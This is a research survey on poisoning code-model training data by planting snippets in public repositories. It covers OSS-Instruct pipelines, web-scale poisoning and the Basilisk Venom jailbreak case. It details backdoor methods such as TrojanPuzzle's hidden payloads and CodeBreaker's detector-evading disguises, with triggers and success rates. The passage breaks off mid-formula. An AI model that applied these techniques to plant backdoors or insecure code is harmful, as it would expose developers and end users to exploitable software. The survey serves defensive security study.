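# Poisoning code instruction data by planting snippets in public repositories

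## How public code becomes training tasks, and where an attacker could enter

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model by corrupting part of its training data. The attack takes effect when the developer trains the model on that data, without the attacker touching the model itself. Models that write software are an obvious target because much of their training data comes from GitHub and similar hosts, where anyone with an account can publish code.

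In the simplest version of the attack, the model trains directly on the attacker's files. For many current datasets, a developer instead shows a few lines of public code to one language model, asks it to invent a programming exercise with a solution, and trains a second model on the result. The attacker's lines can then influence the second model only through what the first one writes, so whether the attack works depends on how the exercises are generated.

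### Instruction tuning, teachers and students

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of files and web pages. The resulting model can continue a program but doesn't reliably do what a person asks. Developers usually address this with instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of requests and good responses.

*OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) notes that human annotators can write those pairs well, but often at prohibitive cost. Developers therefore let one model, the teacher, write the pairs, and train another, the student, on them. Early datasets of this kind drew on few original tasks. Code Alpaca, a 2023 set of 20,000 programming instructions, grew out of 21 seed tasks. A rival method, Code Evol-Instruct, started from Code Alpaca and used five rules of thumb to make its tasks harder.

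Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Magicoder* that such datasets inherit the biases of the teacher and of the few tasks it starts from. To reduce these biases, they showed the teacher a different piece of real code each time, a method they called OSS-Instruct (OSS stands for open-source software). They used it to train the Magicoder models, first released in December 2023.

### OSS-Instruct step by step

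The code came from a seed corpus called starcoderdata, a filtered version of The Stack, which is a large public collection of source files under permissive licences. Wei and colleagues took 80,000 files from it, 40,000 in Python and 5,000 each in C++, Java, TypeScript, Shell, C#, Rust, PHP and Swift. They cut a random run of 1 to 15 consecutive lines, called the seed snippet, from each file. The cut ignores where functions begin or end, so a snippet may be half a function or a few import statements.

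Every snippet went into the same prompt. The prompt tells the teacher that it excels at writing programming problems, then asks it to "gain inspiration from the following random code snippet" and return a problem description and a solution. The description must be completely self-contained, including any context, variables or code the problem depends on. The solution must be comprehensive and correct.

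The prompt's requirement that problems be self-contained can lead the teacher to copy lines from the snippet into the problem. The prompt also asks for correct code without mentioning security, and code can work correctly in normal use but still be insecure. For example, a login page that lets an intruder insert commands into its database query may still pass every test of ordinary use.

Wei and colleagues chose OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 as the teacher for its low cost. To keep each solution consistent with its problem, they used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) instead of sampling. Greedy decoding also makes the output nearly repeatable, so an auditor with the same teacher and a suspect snippet can regenerate the task and inspect it.

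Wei and colleagues cleaned the data only lightly. They removed samples that were identical or shared a seed snippet, and nine more that overlapped with their evaluation benchmarks. They deliberately kept some noisy samples, such as incomplete solutions. About 75,000 samples remained. Since no two samples shared a snippet and each snippet came from a different file, one planted file could corrupt at most one sample, or about 0.0013% of the dataset.

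Wei and colleagues trained the student, an open model with 7 billion parameters called CodeLlama-Python-7B, for two passes over the 75,000 pairs. Its score on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems, rose from 34.1% to 55.5%. They also tried skipping the teacher, training the same base model on 75,000 pairs of comments and functions collected directly from the same seed files. The HumanEval+ score did not change, and the average over six other programming languages fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. These results give developers a good reason to use a teacher for performance rather than security, so any protection that the rewriting gives against poison is a by-product.

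Wei and colleagues also generated 20,000 pairs with a weaker teacher, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The student trained on them reached 55.5% on HumanEval+, well above the teacher's 39.6%. They suggest that the snippets give the teacher useful context, so it writes better solutions than it would unaided, and that tuning activates abilities the student already had. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. If the first is even partly right, a snippet's content affects the student, which a poisoning attack requires.

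*Magicoder* acknowledges in its impact statement that whoever runs the method could misuse it to deliberately generate vulnerable code. The statement does not discuss an outsider who supplies the snippets.

### The attack as a chain

In security research, the payload is the insecure or malicious code that the attacker wants the student to produce. A trigger is a feature of the prompt, such as a particular phrase or function name, that makes a poisoned model produce the payload. A model that produces the payload only when the trigger is present has a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has corrupted, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts for which the model produces the payload. Attackers want a high success rate with a low poisoning rate because every extra poisoned sample adds cost and exposure, as Lee, Tsai and colleagues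 (2026) point out in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*.

For a dataset built with OSS-Instruct, the attack is a chain of seven links, and a break in any of them ends it.

1. **Publication.** The attacker puts a planted file on a public host. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes the barriers to this as minimal. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) lists further ways in: pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects), posts on developer forums, and manipulation of the stars and forks that signal a project's popularity.
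2. **Collection.** The file has to be online when somebody copies the host's contents into a corpus. These copies have dates. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, for example, used GitHub code up to November 2023, and nothing that appeared later could have entered.
3. **Cleaning.** The file has to get past filters for licence, quality and duplication.
4. **Selection.** The developer has to draw the file from a far larger corpus, and the random cut has to land on the planted passage, the lines that carry the attack.
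5. **Task writing.** The teacher has to carry the payload, and the trigger if there is one, into the problem or the solution.
6. **Learning.** Enough poisoned pairs have to reach the student for it to pick up the pattern, against the pull of all the clean ones.
7. **Use.** Somebody has to give the finished model a prompt that brings the payload out, and then run the code.

The first five links determine how many poisoned pairs exist. Suppose the attacker plants *n* files. Let *c* be the share that a corpus collects, *s* the share of those that survive cleaning, *d* the share of those that become seeds containing the planted passage, and *t* the share of those whose payload the teacher passes on. Where one file yields at most one pair, as in Magicoder, the expected number of poisoned pairs is *n* × *c* × *s* × *d* × *t*, and dividing by the size of the dataset gives the poisoning rate. The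 attacker fully controls only *n*. Because the shares multiply, moderate losses add up fast. If each share is one half, on average only one planted file in sixteen produces a poisoned pair.

Studies of poisoned code models usually start later in the chain. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* describes an attacker who alters functions and their descriptions in a popular repository through pull requests. The altered functions and descriptions then enter a dataset, and developers train on them without a teacher rewriting anything. Findings from such studies carry over well to the publication and learning links, but they offer little evidence about task writing, the link that OSS-Instruct adds.

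### Two aims, and the insecure code already there

An attacker may want insecure code to become more common in everything the student model writes. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which Cotroneo and colleagues showed that code generators produce unsafe code after an attacker alters even a small portion of their training data. An attacker with this aim needs no trigger, because any ordinary request in the right area, such as for a function that stores passwords, can produce the insecure code. However, a developer who runs a standard security test on the finished model has a fair chance of noticing the problem.

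A backdoor is harder to notice. The same overview describes AFRAIDOOR, an attack that embeds triggers in code snippets and leaves the model's performance on clean inputs intact. A security test that doesn't contain the trigger would not reveal the backdoor. But a backdoor is also harder to plant in a dataset built from seed snippets, because the trigger and payload must survive the teacher's rewriting together. A teacher that keeps the flawed function but renames everything around it destroys the backdoor, though it still adds another insecure example to the data.

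Some problems in training data are separate from both aims and need no attacker. Public repositories contain many honest mistakes, which enter training data by the same route as planted files. Huang and colleagues ran pattern searches over their GitHub code to replace passwords and other personal details with placeholders, a precaution they needed because programmers do leave passwords in public files. They also report that pretraining data contains so much outdated library usage that models sometimes call functions in ways that no longer work.

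This background of accidental flaws makes it harder to audit a dataset for poisoning. Insecure solutions among the generated tasks don't prove an attack, because the seed may have been written carelessly or the teacher may have introduced the mistake itself. The sign of deliberate planting is that the same flaw appears in the same context more often than careless programmers would produce it. Accidental and planted flaws can do users the same harm, and a filter that removes insecure solutions helps against both.

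### Which pipelines still seed from public code

The method has spread well beyond Magicoder. In November 2024, Huang and colleagues wrote that the use of real code snippets as seeds had been widely adopted, and datasets and technical reports published in 2025 and 2026 support this. The pipelines differ in how far removed the student model's training text is from the public code.

*OpenCodeInstruct*, from a group at NVIDIA, uses public code indirectly. With 5 million samples, it was the largest open dataset of its kind when it appeared in 2025. Ahmad and colleagues started from whole Python functions, with their documentation, in The Stack v2, the successor to The Stack, and dropped any that failed a type check, overlapped with benchmarks, had poor documentation or duplicated another. The model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then wrote a task inspired by each function, which gave 1.43 million tasks.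 OSS-Instruct produces a solution along with each task, but Ahmad and colleagues discarded these solutions.

The tasks and 25,443 competition problems seeded another round, in which a model either modified a single task or wrote new ones when given several. This produced nearly 9 million tasks. Cleaning, which included removing tasks with Python code in their text, left about 5 million, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote new solutions for them. Two rounds of writing therefore separate a planted function from the final task, and the model that writes the final solution is never given the function.

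The extra round also improves quality, which gives other developers a reason to copy it. Ahmad and colleagues built a 4-million-sample set with plain OSS-Instruct, running the same functions through it three times, and compared it with 4 million of their own samples. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.4% on HumanEval+ after training on the plain set and 73.2% after training on their samples.

Other pipelines stay closer to the original recipe. Huang and colleagues built Educational-Instruct, a set of 110,000 Python examples in OpenCoder's data, by having a model score candidate snippets, using only the best as seeds, and keeping only samples whose code passed generated tests. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes about 3 million pairs produced by a method that includes OSS-Instruct. The seeds included notebooks, programming discussions and GitHub snippets with high quality scores, and filters removed samples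 with syntax errors, low correctness or low difficulty.

NVIDIA has continued this practice over several generations of its models, but it uses the generated pairs in pretraining, before any instruction tuning. *Nemotron-H* (2025) uses Mixtral 8x22B to write problems inspired by sampled source code in 11 programming languages and then solve them, with clearly invalid solutions removed "on a minimal-effort basis". *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) does the same with short snippets from GitHub code, after filtering by licence and removing exact and near duplicates. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA collected more GitHub code, up to 15 April 2025, and used Qwen3 32B to write questions and answers from it.

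These refreshes matter to an attacker because each one can bring in files created since the last. In the latest, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds 173 billion tokens of GitHub code up to 30 September 2025. The new code went in as raw source, and the list of new training data includes no new questions seeded from it.

In one recent design, the teacher does not rewrite the code that the student learns to produce. In *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* (2026), a model selects a passage from the middle of a GitHub Python file and writes an instruction to go with it. A pattern-matching step checks that the passage was extracted accurately. A payload in that passage would therefore reach the student word for word.

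Developers also reuse released datasets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training on five kinds of synthetic data from NVIDIA's second code release, including questions and answers grounded in repository code. *CODEBLOCK* (2026), a study of how to select training data, draws its pool of 300,000 examples from OpenCodeInstruct. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists task descriptions and generated tests among its data derived from code, alongside synthetic question-answer sets. A poisoned pair in a popular release would reach every model trained on it, including models whose developers collected no public code themselves.

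Training data for coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, is also moving away from snippets. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team builds tasks from whole repositories and pull requests. The team creates a runnable environment for each pull request, with tests that must distinguish the buggy version from the fixed one. A parallel pipeline inserts bugs into existing projects and yields about 800,000 tasks. The team uses web pages as seeds for single questions and answers. To poison the repository tasks, an attacker would have to supply a working project or a believable bug fix. That is more work than publishing a file, but it would also expose the model to far more of the attacker's code.

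Developers currently use snippet seeding, and there are roughly two views on whether it exposes models to attack. One is that the attack is practical because anyone can publish code, developers collect it in bulk, and small amounts of poisoned data have been enough to corrupt other code models. The other is that synthesis blocks the attack because a planted file will rarely become a seed, and a teacher model that writes a new task and its own solution will usually omit the payload.

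## The case that planting is practical: evidence from web-scale datasets

The best evidence that outsiders can place data where models will train on it comes from image collections and Wikipedia, not from code. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that a vast literature on poisoning assumes the attacker can alter the training set. They found two ways to do this that require little money or skill and no inside knowledge. Both depend on changing web content when nobody is checking it.

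### Buying expired domains

Maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, to save storage and avoid copyright and privacy problems. Each user then downloads the images separately. LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images, work this way. The list stays fixed, but whoever controls an address can change the image behind it. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address.

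An attacker can legally take over an address by buying its domain name after the owner stops paying for it. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022, checked which expired ones were for sale, and ranked those by the number of images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M (roughly 40,000 or 75,000 images). Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

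Owning a domain helps the attacker only if people still download the dataset. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on their domains. In six months, they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

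They also tested whether so few images can change a model. They looked for purchasable addresses whose captions already contained a chosen word, such as "apple", because an attacker cannot edit the captions. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced the images at 1,000 of those addresses with a single unrelated picture, and did the same for nine other words. They then trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the altered copy. For 60% of the words, the model labeled the unrelated picture with the chosen word, although the 1,000 images for each word made up only 0.00025% of the dataset. A similar attack made the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag harmless pictures as unsafe, with a success rate above 90%.

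Each of these rates is rough because it comes from only ten targets. The $60 figure also doesn't apply to this experiment, because it is the price of whichever images are cheapest. Carlini and colleagues needed images with suitable captions and allowed up to $1,000 for each group of ten targets, which almost any attacker could still afford.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, a smaller dataset for which they had the original pictures, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of its domains with altered images.

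The defence is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and for the user to discard any image whose hash doesn't match. Six of the datasets have since added hashes. But the check also rejects images that have been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes.

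The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks these checks. Their reply is a good defence of the paper, but the objection matters for code, because some code corpora are distributed in a way that rules out split-view poisoning.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

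The other attack, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a short time. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and instead publishes complete copies, called snapshots, which many developers use for training. A malicious edit therefore only has to stay up until Wikipedia copies the article. Even if volunteers remove it minutes later, it remains in the snapshot.

To time the edit, the attacker has to know when Wikipedia will copy a particular article. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the job takes nearly a day. Several programs run in parallel, each working through its share of the articles in numerical order at a steady speed. An article's delay after the start is therefore nearly the same each time, which gives a simple estimate:

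*copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (article's copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)*

Wikipedia doesn't publish when it copies each article, but an attacker can work it out from which edits made it into the last snapshot. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the next copying time to within about 30 minutes, though the true time was itself uncertain by a similar amount.

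A malicious edit to Wikipedia fails if it comes after the article is copied or if a volunteer reverts it before then. Carlini and colleagues found in 18 months of edit records that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They combined the reversion times with the error in their predictions of when articles would be copied, and estimated that an attacker who edited at the best moment could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Many smaller editions were more vulnerable because Wikipedia copies them faster and on a more predictable schedule.

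Carlini and colleagues calculated the 6.5% figure without editing any articles, for ethical reasons. The calculation uses cautious timing assumptions and allows only one attempt per article. However, it ignores rate limits and bans, which would stop anyone who tried to edit millions of articles, and Carlini and colleagues concede that such rates are unlikely in practice. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through, about one in fifteen, since an attacker who needs only a few pages can keep trying.

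Wikipedia could make the attack much harder by copying articles in random order, or by delaying each snapshot and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending that delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

### How far the parallel with code hosts holds

Putting a file on GitHub is easier than either of these attacks. The attacker doesn't have to take over someone else's web address or time an edit so that it is copied before volunteer editors revert it, and can leave the file up until a dataset builder copies it.

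Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Stack* how this copying worked for the corpus that later supplied Magicoder's seeds. They took 220.92 million repository names from a public log of GitHub activity between January 2015 and March 2022. They tried to download all of these repositories between November 2021 and June 2022, and succeeded with 137.36 million. Owners had deleted some of the rest or made them private. An attacker could not have predicted the day of copying, but would not have needed to as long as the planted file stayed up.

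Once the file is in the corpus, deleting the original does not remove the copy. Kocetkov and colleagues let programmers ask to have their code removed, but the removal takes effect only in the next release. An attacker could therefore take down the repository and leave the payload in circulation. An investigator can also still find the file in the corpus, as evidence, after it has disappeared from GitHub. Kocetkov and colleagues did not scan the whole collection for malware, and they warned users that it might contain some.

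Split-view poisoning doesn't work against a corpus like The Stack, which contains the files themselves. Everyone who downloads a given version gets the same code, and nobody can change it by taking over a repository later. The attacker has to act before collection, without knowing which developers will use the result. A corpus published as a list of repositories would be more exposed. According to Kocetkov and colleagues, the builders of an earlier code dataset, PolyCoder, released a catalogue of the repositories and files they had downloaded. Anyone who rebuilds a dataset from such a catalogue gets whatever the repositories contain at that point, unless they check the files against hashes.

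The parallel is weakest on inclusion. Carlini and colleagues write that their attacks "guarantee" that malicious examples will appear in the dataset. This is fair for split-view poisoning, because once the attacker buys a listed image's domain, the image reaches everyone who downloads the full dataset. It fits frontrunning less well, given the odds of one in fifteen. For instruction data built from seed snippets, even certain entry into the corpus would not be enough, because the developer would still have to draw the planted passage as a seed. The results from image datasets and Wikipedia therefore support the publication and collection steps, but not the selection of seeds.

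Entry is uncertain even for ordinary pretraining data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, criticise the earlier work for studying a few known sources and not following the poison through cleaning. Wikipedia, they point out, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining corpus. They looked instead at comments that an attacker could post on ordinary web pages, and estimated the losses at each stage:

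- 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments planted on those pages survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the surviving comments passed Dolma 3's filters for form, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives a 0.13% chance of inclusion, so an attacker would have to try about 750 pages for each one that reached the corpus. Graf and colleagues inserted the text into stored copies of pages rather than posting it on live sites, and they warn that real sites may have protections against automated posting that don't appear in these copies. They also found online advertisements useless to an attacker because the adverts' content never appeared in the plain text that crawlers collect.

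They still consider the comment attack feasible, since software can post comments in bulk. The percentages don't apply to GitHub, where a planted file stands alone and faces different filters. But there too, most planted material is probably lost before training, so the attacker has to make up for it with volume.

### Has planted repository text reached a trained model?

Planting snippets in public repositories is probably a practical way to poison code instruction data, but no public evidence proves it. Proof would require finding a planted file in a model's training data and linking that file to the model's behavior, and no reported case includes both steps.

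The best-known candidate is Basilisk Venom, a case from January 2025. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), published by the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, describes it first-hand. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, kept a public GitHub repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models. A user then asked DeepSeek's R1 model to look up what Pliny had said about freeing AI models and to free itself in the same way. According to this account, R1 dropped its restrictions even though it had no internet access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository.

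That is a reasonable guess, but Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator did not inspect any training data, and they report no confirmation from DeepSeek. They also describe no control, such as the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. Without one, it is hard to rule out that the wording of the request alone got past the safety rules, or that R1 had learned about Pliny from news and social media.

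Around the same time, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics with an 11-word prompt. The news site The Stack (unrelated to the code corpus) reported that the jailbreak worked through the model's search tool, which fetched text Pliny had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while answering. He added that the same text could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the repositories. The reported lack of internet access is therefore central to the R1 case, because it rules out the simpler explanation that the model fetched the text through search.

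Later retellings make Basilisk Venom sound more like code poisoning than it was. The security company Lakera describes prompts hidden in code comments on GitHub, but in the first-hand account, hiding instructions in a code snippet is only a hypothetical example, and the actual source was an open collection of jailbreaks. The model's behaviour was also a jailbreak, not insecure code. Even if Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator are right about the training data, the case shows only that text from a public repository can influence a model, not that the model would learn to write vulnerable programs.

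A cryptocurrency theft is better evidence that malicious text has reached code-writing models. In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on a trading site that had no official programming interface. The code sent the user's private wallet key to a fraudulent web address, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers had spread documentation for the fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust.

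To test whether this was an isolated case, Chen and colleagues took pages from databases of known scams and had language models turn them into ordinary programming requests. They gave these requests to four production models. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. Every request came from a subject that scammers were already targeting, so this figure does not measure the rate for everyday programming.

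They then took 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code and tried them on seven newer models released in 2025. The newer models produced malicious code for between 12.9% and 47.3% of the requests. About a quarter of the requests named a scam site, which a model might have repeated, but DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 still gave a malicious address for 505 of the 1,035 requests that named none.

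Chen and colleagues infer that the models absorbed the addresses in training, which is the most likely explanation for much of what they found. But they did not trace any address to a repository. The scam sites are public web pages, so a crawler could have collected the addresses from them rather than from GitHub. A model can also make up a plausible address that a scammer happens to own. And a web address is a short string that a model can memorise, so these results are weak evidence about whether planted examples can teach a model an insecure way of writing code.

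Some people are now trying to do that kind of damage deliberately. Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a January 2026 campaign that gives website owners links to an almost endless supply of faulty code, to hide in pages where AI crawlers will pick it up. The campaign uses websites rather than repositories, and Futurism did not identify any model that it has harmed.

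## The case that poisoned code steers code models: from code completion to TrojanPuzzle

Researchers have repeatedly made code models write insecure programs by adding files to the models' training data. In these experiments, the model trains on the attacker's files directly, without a teacher rewriting them first. The results show what a training text must contain for each kind of attack to work, and therefore what a teacher's rewrite would have to preserve.

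Most of the experiments concern code completion, in which a model suggests the next piece of a program as the programmer types. Because the victim writes the prompt, the trigger has to be something programmers will type anyway, such as a call to an encryption library.

### Insecure options in autocompletion

The earliest of these attacks comes from Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*. They picked three places where a programmer makes a security choice, and tried to make the model suggest a weak option that is still valid code:

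- ECB, an encryption mode that reveals repeated content in the encrypted data.
- SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for protecting network connections.
- A low number of rounds when turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess.

To make the poison, they collected real lines in which programmers make these choices, swapped in the weak option, and inserted one such line at a random place in each of 800 ordinary Python files. For ECB and SSLv3, they added another 800 files that used other features of the same libraries, so the model would still complete those features correctly. The files had to be valid Python but didn't have to work.

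Schuster and colleagues then trained two completion models on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories plus the poison. In the GPT-2-based model, ECB went from never to always being the top suggestion. SSLv3 rose from 2.2% to 90.5%, and the low number of rounds from 0.6% to 77.4%. Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor, was harder to poison. SSLv3 became its top suggestion in 39.5% of cases, but ECB never did. Neither model became less accurate on other code.

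These percentages are high partly because the task was narrow. For ECB and SSLv3, the simulated editor first discarded every suggestion that was not a valid library option, which left only a few alternatives to the payload. Getting a model to write a whole insecure function is harder.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit the attack to a single software project. They added text that identifies the project, such as an unusual import line, to files with the weak option, ECB, and supplied other files that had the secure option but not that text. For GPT-2, they used 3,000 files of each kind. ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of cases inside the targeted projects and 22.0% elsewhere. When they instead tuned the finished model on the poison themselves, the figures were 73.6% and 0.3%. An attacker who can only publish files therefore has much less control over who receives the payload.

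The available defences were poor. Two methods look for unusual activity inside the model when it reads a poisoned file. Even when given the attacker's own files as examples, they wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean files. Fine-pruning, which removes little-used parts of the model and then retrains it on clean code, largely stopped GPT-2 from suggesting the payload first. But it lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia.

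### How TrojanPuzzle hides part of the payload

In the Schuster attack, the weak option appears openly in the training files. A developer can look for it with static analysis, which searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) designed two attacks to avoid this detection and compared them with a baseline attack. In all three, the attacker controls only data.

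The baseline, SIMPLE, adapts the Schuster attack to longer payloads. The attacker takes a real file and replaces a secure function call with an insecure one. In COVERT, the attacker places the altered file inside a docstring, a block of explanatory text that Python does not run and static analysis tools usually skip. The attacker must include the whole file, because a model trained on docstrings containing only the payload would learn to suggest it only inside docstrings.

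TrojanPuzzle goes further by leaving a telltale word out of the payload. It requires a payload that shares a word with a line the victim will already have written. One of the test cases involves Flask, a Python library for building websites. The insecure call contains the word "render", and so does the import line at the top of 98% of the relevant files. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker makes 16 copies of each poisoned file.
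2. In each copy, a different random word replaces "render", both in the import line and in the payload. No copy contains the real payload.
3. The model trains on the copies and learns a substitution pattern, in which the word in the import line reappears in the call.
4. A programmer later writes the normal import line, which contains "render". The model copies the word into the call and so completes a payload it has never seen.

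Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attacks on CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce. They fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter version on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. The poisoned files were 16 copies of each of 10 base files. They used the same number of copies for SIMPLE and COVERT to keep the comparison fair, although a real attacker would probably do better with more varied files.

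They ran the experiment for four types of weakness:

- Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser.
- Path traversal, which lets a user read files outside the intended folder.
- Unsafe deserialization, in which loading a data file can run hidden code.
- SQL injection, in which a user's input changes a database query.

For each type, they set aside 40 files the model had not seen, cut each one off just before the secure call, and asked the model to continue. An attack succeeded on a prompt if at least one of the first 10 (or 50) suggestions contained the payload. They tried three settings for how random the suggestions were and reported the best. The rates below are averages over the four weaknesses.

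| Model and training | Suggestions counted | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, average over three epochs | 10 | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| Same | 50 | 56.88% | 54.58% | 38.54% |
| 350 million parameters, after the third epoch | 10 | 36.88% | 36.25% | 16.88% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files (0.1% poisoned), average over three epochs | 10 | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.00% |
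| 2.7 billion parameters, average over three epochs | 10 | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, after the third epoch | 10 | 28.75% | 28.13% | 15.00% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Before tuning, the smaller model produced the payload for 12.5% of the path traversal prompts, 2.5% of the SQL injection prompts and none of the others, an average of less than 4%. The poison therefore had a large effect. But the counting rule makes the payload look more common than it would be for a programmer who sees one suggestion at a time.

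COVERT did about as well as SIMPLE, so the model learned from code in docstrings almost as readily as from live code. TrojanPuzzle was about half as successful, which makes sense because the model has to infer the payload instead of memorising it.

More training weakened the attacks. This surprised Aghakhani and colleagues, because image classifiers fit poison more closely as training goes on. In the path traversal experiment, success within ten suggestions fell between the second and tenth epochs from 72.5% to 45% for SIMPLE, from 77.5% to 50% for COVERT and from 52.5% to 17.5% for TrojanPuzzle. They did not establish why. Developers can't rely on this as a defence, because tuning often stops after two or three epochs, as it did for Magicoder.

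The attacks also seemed to work better when the insecure code was already common. All three did worst on cross-site scripting, where the payload occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories that Aghakhani and colleagues had collected. They did best on path traversal and unsafe deserialization, where the payloads occurred 504 and 87 times.

Each attack leaves traces that a defender could find. A published rule for the static analysis tool Semgrep identified every SIMPLE file in the cross-site scripting experiment. A defender who knows the payload could find the COVERT files with a plain text search. TrojanPuzzle's copies are nearly identical, so near-deduplication might remove them. Aghakhani and colleagues expect that a careful attacker could evade deduplication, but they don't report testing this.

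The TrojanPuzzle paper tested fine-pruning only on path traversal. After ten epochs of retraining on 10,000 clean files, the attack success rate was still 55% for SIMPLE, 52.5% for COVERT and 25% for TrojanPuzzle. The retraining data also has to be clean, because three epochs of retraining did not reduce the success of any attack when only ten poisoned files were added to that data.

### Disguised payloads and more flexible triggers

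Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, pointed out two weaknesses in COVERT and TrojanPuzzle. A developer may strip comments and docstrings before training. Even if the attack works, the model writes the insecure call as live code, which static analysis can catch.

Yan and colleagues' own attack, CodeBreaker, also requires control of data only. The attacker asks GPT-4 to rewrite the payload until detection tools no longer recognise it, keeping it just as dangerous, and puts the result in live code. The code model then learns the disguised version, so a tool that missed it in the training data will probably miss it in the output too. Yan and colleagues tested the disguises on 15 vulnerabilities, against five static analysis tools and several language models.

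The disguises work less well against newer models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the CodeBreaker paper, generated 300 payloads with the CodeBreaker method and asked models to find the flaws. GPT-4 found 36% of the payloads disguised against static analysis and 12% of those disguised against GPT-4 itself. GPT-5 mini found about 95% of both. But attackers can use newer models too, and the same study used GPT-5 to write a payload that GPT-5 failed to detect.

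The 2026 study also shows that the older attacks still work on more recent models. Yan and colleagues used SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker to poison three models with about 7 billion parameters, including CodeLlama-7B-Python, the base model for Magicoder, at poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. They then tested CodeScan, a scanner that looks for insecure code a model produces with suspicious consistency. When they gave each model ordinary prompts followed by the payload's first token, CodeScan recovered the payload from 82 of 84 poisoned models.

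Nearly all the models had therefore learned the payload. But this doesn't show how often a programmer would receive it, because the test supplied the payload's first token. The poisoning rates were also 5 to 25 times the 0.2% that Aghakhani and colleagues used.

A practical limit of TrojanPuzzle is that the trigger and the payload must share a word. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, removed this requirement. They describe TrojanPuzzle as a special case in which the model learns to copy a word from the trigger into the payload unchanged. In their version, the model learns to turn one word into another:

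*M(t) = the token whose embedding is closest to φ(t) + d, where d = φ(payload word) − φ(trigger word)*

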